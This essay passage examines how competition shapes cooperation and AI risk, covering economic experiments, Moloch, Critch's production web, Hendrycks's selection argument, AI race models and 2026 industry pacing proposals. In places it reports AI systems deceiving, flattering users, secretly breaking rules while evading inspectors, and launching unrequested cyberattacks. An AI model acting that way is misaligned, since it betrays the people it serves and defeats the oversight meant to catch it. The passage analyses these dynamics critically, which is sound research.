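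They also ran a public-goods game in Paris. In each of 19 rounds, paired players each received €10 and could put some of it into a pot, which grew by half before the two shared it equally. In the competitive version, a pair got its pot only if it had put in at least as much as a rival pair. Players in the ordinary version typically gave about €2 at first and less than €1 by the end. Those in the competitive version started at nearly €5 and soon gave more than €6. Afterwards, 67 percent of players in the competitive version said that people can be trusted, compared with 51 percent in the ordinary version.

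Selfishness alone could explain much of the extra giving. Suppose your partner and both rivals put in all their money. In the ordinary version, you would end up with €15 if you gave everything and €17.50 if you gave nothing. When the pairs compete, giving nothing would forfeit the pot and leave you with €10, so you would earn more by giving. Darwinian Business' *Cultural group selection in the workplace* (2018) quotes a similar objection from the researcher Oliver Scott Curry, that nearly every theory predicts more cooperation when cooperation is more rewarding.

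The rise in trust is harder to explain this way. Players became more trusting after seeing others give generously, and it made no difference whether the generous players were partners, who raised their earnings, or rivals, who lowered them. They seem to have learned something about people in general. But trust is a belief that a person can form without giving anything up.

### Rivals inside the group and outside it

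These findings conflict less if we ask who is competing with whom. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016) put 168 students in Valencia into groups of four and varied what happened to the losers after ten rounds.

| What happened after ten rounds | Average contribution before it |
|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 35% |
| **Groups learned how they ranked** | 42% |
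| **The lowest-earning third of individuals dropped out** | 36% |
| **The lowest-earning third of groups dropped out** | 92% |

Contributing helped a player survive only when whole groups competed, as in the earlier example of selection between groups. An outside threat made people cooperate, but once the weakest groups had gone and the threat was over, contributions in the surviving groups fell from 85 percent to 28 percent over the next ten rounds.

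Competition between individuals did not reduce contributions in Valencia, though they were already low. *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness* (Liu, Lin and Xin, 2014) reports an experiment in which people who knew each other could entrust money to one another. They entrusted more when they were competing, whether with other groups or with members of their own, but competing within their own group made them less trustworthy.

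Together, the studies suggest that exchange makes people fairer to strangers and that rivalry between groups makes people more helpful to their own side. Rivalry between individuals makes them behave slightly worse, if it has any effect. These findings fit Montesquieu's view better than Marx's, but loyalty within groups doesn't make races between them safer, because it makes the groups more formidable rivals.

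### Worse outcomes from the same people

A market can produce worse outcomes without changing anyone's values, because it can give the least careful people more influence. So even if competition has only weak effects on people's morals, that wouldn't refute the second premise.

Suppose one builder in ten would skip a safety check to save money, and that skipping it always produces the lowest bid. A town that hires a builder at random gets unsafe work 10 percent of the time. If ten builders bid and the town takes the lowest price, it gets unsafe work whenever at least one of them skips the check. That happens 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even though the builders are no less honest than in the first case.

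If competition lowered every builder's standards by 0.086 standard deviations, the average effect that Huber and colleagues found, the share willing to skip the check would rise from 10 percent to about 12 percent, and the town would get unsafe work 71 percent of the time instead of 65. In this example, the change in character does little harm compared with the bidding itself. Better morals would not help much either, since the town would still get unsafe work 40 percent of the time if only 5 percent of builders were willing to skip the check.

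The example assumes that the town can't tell which builders skipped the check. If an inspector could spot and reject every unsafe bid, competition would help the town, because at least one of ten builders would almost certainly have done the check, and the town could hire the cheapest builder who had.

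## How competition became a theory of existential risk

In the last example, the town gets more unsafe work even though no builder becomes less honest. If the builders who win bids also expand and train apprentices, carelessness will spread through the trade even if nobody wants it. This is the selection argument, which Kemp used to explain why warlike states spread. In the past twenty years or so, other writers have applied it to the future of humanity as a whole.

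### Bostrom's digital minds and Alexander's rats

Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined minds that run on computers and can copy and edit themselves. In one scenario, they hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs because this is more efficient, until nothing conscious remains. In another, they stay conscious, but those who spend time on art, jokes or friendship are outcompeted by those who only work. The economy could flourish in both cases, but both would be existential catastrophes by Bostrom's definition because humanity would have lost most of its potential. He thought that, under some conditions, only a global authority that changed what competition rewards could prevent these outcomes.

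The blogger Scott Alexander popularised the idea in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), named after the devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". The essay lists 14 traps, from arms races to cancer. In one, rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until food runs short. Rats that give up art to look for food then leave more offspring, and after a few generations no rat makes art.

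Alexander thinks people have escaped this so far for four reasons: they have had resources to spare, bodies have limits, businesses and politicians have to please people, and people can coordinate. Automation most directly threatens the need to please people. A coffee plantation has to treat its pickers well enough to keep them, but it no longer has to if a robot can pick coffee more cheaply.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour, and that niceness could win if people were only 95 percent selfish. This is a reasonable reply to the traps that resemble public-goods games, in which many people contribute if others do. It doesn't answer the rat story, because a slightly kinder rat still leaves fewer offspring. A better reply there is that people in rich countries have had fewer children as food became more plentiful.

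### Critch's production web

In 2020 the AI researchers Andrew Critch and David Krueger argued in a report, ARCHES, that making each AI system obey its owner may not be enough, because many owners will be using many systems at once. Critch illustrated the danger in 2021 with a story about a "production web".

In the story, companies automate their managers as well as their workers, because automated companies are faster. They also trade more and more with each other. A mine might sell ore to a steelmaker, which sells steel to a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine. No human has to work for these companies or buy from them. By the time people realise that the companies are using up farmland and drinking water, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Humanity dies out, although no company intended to kill anyone.

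This could happen only if the circle works without people, nobody charges the companies for the damage, and owners and governments miss every chance to intervene. The last condition is the hardest to believe, because shareholders also need water to survive. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that AI systems that really did what their owners wanted would not behave like this. But like the herders on Hardin's pasture, each owner might think her own contribution to the damage was small. Later work on gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as economies, states and cultures stop depending on people, examines how owners and governments could lose the power to intervene.

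### Hendrycks's three conditions

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) turned these stories into a general argument about AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals with little supervision. It starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. The conditions don't mention genes, so they can apply to ideas or machines.

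Hendrycks expects AI agents to vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. One company might tell its agent not to break the law, while another might tell its agent not to get caught. Such variation is plausible in agents' instructions but less so in the underlying models, because a few developers make the leading ones and millions of people use copies of them. Less variation would weaken selection, though a flaw shared by every copy would be dangerous even without selection.

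New AI systems also resemble old ones, since developers reuse data and methods and imitate their rivals' successes. But in an appendix that states the conditions more exactly, Hendrycks adds that inheritance must not itself be biased in any direction. Unlike lions, which can't redesign their cubs, developers who dislike how a model behaves can retrain the next one. They may do it badly, and selection can still operate, but we can't tell from the three conditions whether selection will overpower deliberate design.

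Some AI systems will almost certainly spread faster than others. Accuracy and low cost will help them spread, and some harmful traits may too. For example, a company is more likely to keep an agent that has become entangled in its daily work than one that is easy to remove, even if the entangled agent has no wish to survive.

Hendrycks's example of evolution outside biology, the web browser, is less worrying. Microsoft used its monopoly to push Internet Explorer, but people abandoned it partly because of its reputation for being unstable and insecure, so selection by users favoured safety. Hendrycks also lists languages, musical genres and car designs as evolving under the same three conditions, and does not claim that all of them are dangerous. When these conditions hold, selection will happen, but how dangerous it is depends on what it favours.

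Hendrycks argues from the history of AI that competition favours less safe systems. In 1997 the chess program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov with explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later taught itself to play far better, in ways that are harder to understand, and language models have picked up abilities that their developers did not foresee. This history is weak evidence about competition in particular. Rivalry probably made developers adopt the newer methods sooner, but the methods worked so much better that a monopolist would also have had good reason to adopt them.

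### Why the agents would be selfish

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent spread its own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males have fathered, and the mother then mates again sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon disappear, so the killing is selfish in this sense even though lions know nothing about genes.

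This definition is broad enough to cover a power loom, because Hendrycks counts an AI as selfish if it automates a task and leaves a person jobless. The most widely used AI agents could therefore all be "selfish" without threatening anyone's life. Hendrycks's argument that AI could cause a catastrophe also depends on selection favouring agents that deceive people and seek power.

People evolved to cooperate despite similar pressures, but Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms usually used to explain this won't protect us from AI. Returning favours works only while both sides have something to offer, which is why people seldom cooperate with ravens. Kinship won't help because we are more closely related to cows than to AIs. Competition between groups won't help either if people add nothing to a group of AIs, because groups without people will win. More intelligent agents might also be more moral,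 but that would protect us only if moral truths exist, AIs can discover them and act on them, and those truths are good for humans.

The point about favours is the strongest of these, but it applies only once AIs can do almost everything better than we can. Until then, people can set some of the terms. The comparison with cows is weaker because it switches from information to genes. A language model trained on human writing carries much more human information than a cow does, so it starts from something closer to human culture than to a lion's instincts. That doesn't make it kind, since people can also resemble their enemies.

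Hendrycks places more hope in incentives, in training that works like a conscience, and in coalitions of cooperative agents that restrain selfish ones. He models the coalitions on the foragers Christopher Boehm described, who united against bullies.

### What buyers select for

One objection is that people choose which AI systems to build and buy, and they will choose helpful ones. People bred wolves into dogs, and dogs spread worldwide because they were useful and friendly.

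Hendrycks replies that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive. Careful developers can breed out a harmful trait, but a rival may keep it and outcompete them. It may also be too late to replace an agent once everyone relies on it. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development already counts as natural selection.

But even a buyer under pressure wants an agent that serves the buyer. A shop would get rid of an agent it caught stealing from the till, though it might keep one that misled customers or helped the shop evade tax. Buyers therefore tend to reject agents that they can see harming them, and have much less reason to reject agents that harm others. This objection is a good answer to the fear that every AI will betray its owner, but it doesn't answer Critch's story well, because each company in that story gets what it asked for.

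Whether harmful agents spread can depend on whether anyone detects the harm. If 10 percent of agents secretly break rules, and this lets them leave 1.1 copies for every copy an honest agent leaves, about half of all agents will be rule-breakers after 23 generations. If inspectors remove a fifth of the rule-breakers in each generation, the rule-breakers' share falls to about 0.6 percent over the same period. Removing just over one in eleven each generation is enough to make their share decline.

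Now suppose some of the rule-breakers are subtle enough that inspectors catch only one in twenty. These still leave about 1.045 copies for every honest one, so they keep spreading while the inspections remove the clumsy cheats. Hendrycks makes a similar point about training, which can reward an AI for appearing honest as well as for being honest.

There is some evidence on both sides. In the 2025 paper *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated audiences. When the task was selling products, sales rose by about 6 percent, but deceptive marketing rose by 14 percent. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* connects this result to Alexander's races to the bottom. But real customers can complain. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days because the flattery was so obvious, though a subtler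 fault might have lasted much longer.

### When coordination is not enough

Alexander's traps mix two problems that need different remedies. In *Can Goodness Compete?*, a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes competition that leaves every party worse off from competition that puts good values at a disadvantage even when nobody wastes anything.

An arms race usually leaves everyone worse off, because both countries would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the money on something else. They can both gain from an agreement if each can trust the other to keep it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases because technology may make promises easier to check.

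People with good values might still hope to do well without any agreement, by copying whatever their rivals do to gain resources and using those resources better. Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. It can fail even between two honest investors. Suppose both start with the same amount and earn 10 percent a year, but one reinvests all his income while the other gives a fifth of hers to feed hungry people. After 50 years, his money has grown 117-fold and hers 47-fold, so he owns 71 percent of their combined wealth.

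She could have copied him and given the money away after 50 years, but people who are hungry now can't wait that long. Neither investor has wasted anything. If he only wants growth, she has nothing to offer him in return for growing more slowly.

Carlsmith's extreme case is the "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose locusts and other agents are spreading through space, and an agent that burns up a galaxy reaches the next one 1 percent sooner. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would agree to a ban on burning, because it would rather use the galaxies to make paperclips. The locusts would refuse, because they want to burn galaxies anyway. If all the agents started from the same place, the 1 percent advantage could let the locusts reach each new galaxy first.

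A commenter on the talk is less worried, and sees about an 80 percent chance that defenders have the advantage in space. On that view, ignoring the locusts would lose perhaps a fifth of the future's value. But strong defences protect only places that somebody has already reached. The commenter also fears that a race to launch space probes would favour people who don't stop to think.

Carlsmith's locust is hypothetical, and he uses it only to show how the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. Some of his other examples are more familiar. Good people may refuse to lie or steal, or may have to protect fragile human bodies. He also doubts that the success of liberal societies proves much, since it covers only about a century. His doubt is fair, because defenders of competition take their best evidence from a period when countries needed educated workers and willing taxpayers.

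### The price of stopping the locusts

If no agreement can satisfy the locusts, the remaining option is to stop anyone from creating them or keep them from growing. That could mean limiting reproduction, space settlement, weapons or technical progress. Carlsmith compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. An authority strong enough to enforce such limits forever could become a tyranny, or could stop people from learning anything new.

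A world of locusts might not be worthless. The locusts would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and if consciousness comes with that sort of intelligence, they would be conscious. Carlsmith suggests that people might feel about such a world as they feel about nature, which some find wonderful and others appalling. He still thinks the best futures probably require considerable control over competition. This is a much stronger claim than that an arms race calls for a treaty, and it depends on locust-like agents being likely, which Carlsmith does not try to show in the talk.

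In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi asks what could prevent an "evolutionary future," in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The historical model is the rise of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win when the two groups fought over it. An evolutionary future need not be bad, however. Most people today live longer and more comfortably than either group did.

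Three things could each prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between states, or defences so good that a society can ignore its rivals. The people of the Andaman Islands could ignore farmers until ships arrived. Assadi argues that anyone who thinks an evolutionary future would be inevitable without all three should accept a minimum probability for it:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others).

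If we put each of these at one-half, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 percent. To get it below 1 percent, we would have to be about 78 percent confident in each safeguard in turn, or 99 percent confident in one of them. (If extinction might come first, the overall figure would be lower.)

The argument is weakest in assuming that competition always wins without a safeguard. Assadi mentions that many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels and have not had to stop, even though this seems to put them at an economic disadvantage. Assadi thinks this freedom may be temporary, because people are unusually rich now and technology changes too fast for selection to settle on the most competitive institutions. Hendrycks, by contrast, expects rapid change in AI to speed up selection. Both could be right if AI agents pass through many generations under the same rules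 of competition, but selection has less time to work if the rules keep changing too.

Each of the safeguards could also fail. States might coordinate by depositing money with a third party and losing it if they broke a treaty, or by building machines together to enforce the treaty. But in a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software for nuclear warhead inspections that was meant to look correct while helping one side cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes.

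A world government would avoid the need for treaties but could become a global tyranny. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that such a tyranny might be unusually stable, because its rulers would see no better way of life elsewhere and could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Even a benevolent world government would have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, competition could still determine most of what came later.

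### Capitalism or any kind of competition

Some writers blame capitalism in particular. In *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*, the philosopher Nikhil Venkatesh defines it as a system in which private owners make most decisions about production under the pressure of market competition. He argues that anyone who cares about the long-term future has reason to make the economy less capitalist, and perhaps to replace capitalism. The journalist Garrison Lovely's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), published in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, criticises the companies racing to build powerful AI for profit.

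Alexander, Hendrycks, Carlsmith and Assadi blame competition of any kind, including war and the spread of ideas. The warlike states Kemp describes long predate capitalism, so they fit this broader view better.

The difference would matter if every country replaced its markets with planning but states remained rivals. If the pursuit of profit is the main danger, the race to build AI should slow sharply, because companies would no longer have to satisfy investors or avoid bankruptcy. But generals and ministers would keep the race going if the danger is rivalry in general. Critch's production web could also survive if planners rewarded factories for output and let them supply one another. Carlsmith's problem would remain even if the states made peace, as long as groups with some values could still grow faster than groups with others.

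The Soviet Union is the closest thing to a test of whether capitalism alone is to blame. Its planners took so much river water to grow cotton that most of the Aral Sea dried up, so damage to bystanders does not require a profit motive. It also signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. Sweden, which had a market economy, gave up its plans for an atomic bomb in the 1960s. These cases count against the claim that capitalism is the sole cause. They are weaker evidence about democratic planning, because people in the Soviet Union could not vote out the planners.

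Venkatesh's more modest conclusion, that a less capitalist economy would be safer, could still be true. Markets give a firm little reason to protect people who aren't born yet, because they can't buy anything. Private investors have also paid for much of the recent progress in AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons from the start. Removing the profit motive might therefore slow AI more than it would have slowed nuclear weapons, at least until one government decided that another was getting ahead.

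## Races between AI developers in models, experiments and practice

A race is a contest in which developers gain by being first and can move faster by taking less care. Developers who would all prefer to go slowly can end up racing if each fears that the others will not slow down. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that they wanted to slow down, and one company delayed training its next model. We can now compare the theory with what the companies did.

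### Cutting safety to win

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early mathematical model of an AI race in their 2016 paper *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, but the more safety it gave up, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

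Suppose two equally skilled teams each take enough care to have a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster. Each is equally likely to win, so each has a 45 percent chance of winning safely. If one team cuts its safety to 89 percent, it is certain to win, and its chance of winning safely rises to 89 percent. The other team then has a reason to cut to 88 percent. If the teams care only about winning safely, they keep cutting until no safety is left.

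A team that is far ahead in skill can be more careful, because its rival can't catch up just by being reckless. Armstrong and his colleagues found that the danger tends to grow with the number of teams and with how much each would hate to see another win. It can also grow when the teams know more about one another's abilities, since a team that knows the race is close has more reason to skimp on safety.

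### Two rivals who can watch each other

Each team in that model chooses only once and can't respond to the others, so the model doesn't show whether rivals could slow down together. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can respond to each other. The firms start with equally advanced technology and improve it at the same speed until they decide to stop, after which they can't restart. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

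As long as either firm keeps developing its technology, there is some chance of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. That chance depends only on how advanced the leading firm is, as if the disaster would happen when the leader reached some unknown level of technology. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they go on earning from what they have built.

To decide whether to take another small step, a firm compares the percentage by which the step would raise its future profits with the chance that the step causes a disaster. If its rival is standing still, a step that adds 3 percent to profits is worth a 2 percent risk of losing them all, but not a 4 percent risk.

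Fudenberg and Koh use this comparison to find two limits on how far the leading firm will go. The leader goes at least as far as it would if its rival had never started, and no further than it would if its rival were just as advanced but about to stop. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning a pair of plans that neither firm would gain by changing on its own.

### An example with invented numbers

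The following example is not one of Fudenberg and Koh's, but it uses their method. Two firms share a fixed amount of profit. If their technology levels are t₁ and t₂, then

firm 1's share = e^t₁ ÷ (e^t₁ + e^t₂).

Two firms at the same level get half each, and a firm one unit ahead gets 73 percent. The rate of disaster per unit of time is 0.1 times the leader's level, so the danger grows as the technology advances.

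With this formula, the percentage gain from a small step is proportional to the rival's share, because that is what the firm can still take. Two firms that are level therefore stop when 0.1t = 0.5, so the upper limit is 5. If the rival never started, its share is 1 ÷ (e^t + 1), which equals 0.1t when t is about 1.6, so the lower limit is about 1.6.

We can also work out what happens if one firm stops first and the other sees this and makes its most profitable response.

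| First firm stops at | Second firm stops at | First firm's share | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.6 | 16% | 12% |
| **2** | 2.9 | 29% | 34% |
| **4** | 4.3 | 43% | 60% |
| **5** | 5 | 50% | 71% |

The total profit is the same in every row, so racing does not increase the firms' combined profit. If neither had started, each would have half the profit and there would be no danger. But a firm that stays at zero lets its rival take 84 percent, so each has a strong reason to start. Stopping early makes disaster less likely but leaves the firm with a smaller share. If the firms value the future almost as much as the present, the first to stop does best by stopping at about 2.4. The other continues to about 3.2, and the chance of disaster is 39 percent.

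The example exaggerates the waste, because real technology can increase total value as well as change who gets it. A medical AI that cures a disease is worth some risk even to a firm with no rivals. Fudenberg and Koh's general model allows for such gains.

### Why the firms stop

At the upper limit, a firm no longer gains from taking another step, even if its rival has stopped. If both firms have reached 5 and one stops, the other sees this at once and stops too. The first firm can predict this, so it can stop without fear of being left behind.

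Rational firms in this model therefore stop once the danger is high enough, provided that each can see the other stop. They don't need a treaty, a world government or concern for anyone else. This counts against Civilization Emerging's claim that rivalry combined with powerful technology must destroy itself. But it is only limited reassurance, because everyone can behave rationally and the chance of disaster can still be 71 percent.

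While the risk is low, each firm wants to keep going no matter what its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Once the risk passes the upper limit, each wants to stop if the other stops soon enough, so the difficulty is making sure that both do.

### Slow news and doubtful rivals

In reality, a company may not know for months that a rival has stopped, so Fudenberg and Koh add a random delay before the news arrives. During the delay, the firm that has stopped loses business to a rival that is still improving, and the disaster can still happen. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there are others in which both stop.

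With faster news, every equilibrium ends in a stop. Each firm still prefers to stop second, so the firms may continue for a while past the upper limit. Under some further conditions, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the average delay.

In one of their numerical examples, if we call the unit of time a year, stopping safely together is worth ten years of current profit, and racing forever is worth only about 1.2 years of it. A developer then does better by stopping first as long as its rival takes less than 15 years, on average, to learn that it has stopped. With a delay near that limit, in about 15 cases out of 16 disaster would strike before the rival found out, but the chance that the rival finds out in time is valuable enough to justify stopping.

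That result assumes that each firm knows the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. In the same example, with an average delay of two years, their formulas give these outcomes:

| Chance each firm gives that its rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|
| **Below about 9%** | Both race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| **About 9% to 17%** | They may stop at once or race until disaster |
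| **Above about 17%** | Stopping first can pay, and two rational firms are less likely to race forever |

If two rational firms each see a 50 percent chance that the other is rational, the chance that they race forever is at most about 4 percent. The thresholds in this example are low because racing is so disastrous, and they would be higher if racing were less harmful. But even very good monitoring can't fully replace trust, since a firm gains nothing by showing a crazy rival that it has stopped racing.

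Better monitoring can make it harder for firms to stop racing. Suppose each firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other is rational. If a firm takes two years on average to learn that the other has stopped, both could stop immediately. If the delay falls to 15 months, they can't, because the wait for proof is now short enough to be tempting, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping first to set an example becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about ten months.

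Fudenberg and Koh also consider dangers that remain after the race stops, as they might if existing AI systems stayed in use. A firm then takes another step only if the step would raise its profits by a larger percentage than it raises the sum of the yearly risk and the firm's discount rate. Suppose the discount rate is 5 percent and the step would add one percentage point to the yearly risk. If there is no danger yet, profits would have to rise by more than 20 percent. If the yearly risk is already 15 percent, a rise of just over 5 percent is enough, because the firm has less of a future to lose. Even a severe danger would not stop the race if further steps did not increase it.

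The proof that rivals stop also fails if stopping is reversible, as a pause in training usually is. A firm might then keep racing because it expects its rival to resume. But as in other repeated games, the threat of resuming could help keep both firms stopped at an earlier and safer point.

### People in a laboratory race

Real people may reason less carefully than these firms. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked pairs of online participants to run rival companies. In each round, a player could develop the technology safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

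The player who got furthest won 100 tokens, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. In each round, two safe players also got 1 token each and two unsafe players got 2 each, but if only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other 0.6.

A player who won after playing unsafely risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the experiment. Losers faced no such risk. Average earnings in tokens for a race of nine rounds, the expected length, work out as follows:

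| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Only you unsafe | Only your rival unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| **60%** | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| **90%** | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but people did not play more safely at the higher risk. The researchers had also expected a person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to influence unsafe play, but found that it did not predict how safely people played.

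The payoffs may explain why a higher maximum risk made so little difference. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe round out of nine is enough to turn a tie into a win. Even in the 90 percent version, that one round carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback and raises average earnings from 59 tokens to about 99. So players had a strong reason to take at least one risk in every version.

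After seeing the first results, the researchers added the version with a maximum risk of 10 percent, in which people played unsafely somewhat more often. That difference is hard to interpret because they ran the versions at different times with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent version and 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The maximum risk had no significant effect in regressions that controlled for nationality and other differences.

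### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han also ran analyses they had not planned in advance, using 2,888 decisions by 338 people. In one regression, the odds that a player would choose unsafe development were 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. A player who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time would then choose it about 70 percent of the time.

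This looks like the conditional cooperation that Fischbacher and colleagues found in Zurich, with haste spreading as free riding does. The size of the effect is uncertain. Among players who had just played safely, the odds of an unsafe move were 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafely. In another analysis, which allowed each pair its own general level of risk-taking, they were only 1.3 times as high, and this narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent response to the rival's last move may therefore be a habit that the pair had settled into earlier.

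The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. If both players had just played safely, being a step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this effect was barely significant and lost significance when the researchers left out the player's first-round choice. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead took slightly more risks. Falling behind may well make people reckless, as the losers' behavior in the number-guessing game suggests, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

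Players faced a rival in every version of the experiment, so it can't show how much risk they would have taken without one. In the experiment, a player's haste could ruin only that player, whereas an AI catastrophe would ruin careful developers too. A shared danger might make people more careful, or it might convince them that their own care makes little difference. Fernández Domingos and Han list most of these limits and add that a real race involves many developers, uncertain capabilities and regulation.

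### From Davos to the pacing essays

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." Fudenberg and Koh open their paper with this exchange because it suggests that each company would slow down only if its rivals did, although neither man risked anything by saying so.

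In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that a swarm of AI agents had recently carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, which he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He thought an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the danger.

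Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step whether or not others followed. These evaluators could provide what the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need, a quick and reliable way to learn that a rival has slowed down. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back, and Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

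*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that evening. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers need, had disagreed with the idea.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks (main passage quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

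Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Their colleague Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wrote that the essay was a step in the right direction but did not go far enough.

Both descriptions of the delay could be right. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay could erase as much as half its lead. The world gains much less time, because the rival keeps working and Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research. This difference helps explain why companies rarely hold back alone, even when their leaders sincerely want everyone to slow down.

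Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of such waits. A 14-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped to gain at least a year, and the 60-day wait would provide about a third of that.

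The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he raised that figure to 85.

### Restraint or self-interest

A company that is ahead has a selfish reason to want everyone to slow down. In the example with invented numbers, a firm one unit ahead has 73 percent of the profit and keeps that share if both firms stop. It also has less to gain than its rival from another step. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects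 to letting the industry regulate itself.

Investors did not seem to mind the restraint. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the second essay. A single day's rise is weak evidence, since investors might have been relieved about something else or expected rules that would hold back Anthropic's competitors.

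Self-interest explains less of the delay itself. A company that only wanted to preserve its lead would ask for limits on everyone and keep training until it got them. Anthropic accepted a delay that its rivals had not agreed to match, so the decision counts as cooperation. The company also benefited, since a stolen model would help its competitors. Anthropic seems to have been willing to give up something for safety on its own, but much less than it thought all developers should give up together.

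The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days is also consistent with conditional cooperation. A conditional cooperator would offer a little first and more once others had joined, but so would a company that wanted a good reputation without giving up much. We could tell the two apart if rivals accepted the longer wait and Anthropic then had to honor its offer.

Anthropic's proposals for legislation would limit some of its own freedom. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the five principles, which include required risk assessments, audits and a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Such rules could let a government enforce promises that companies could otherwise break, though they could also burden smaller competitors more than Anthropic.

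### What to measure, and what to keep secret

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).
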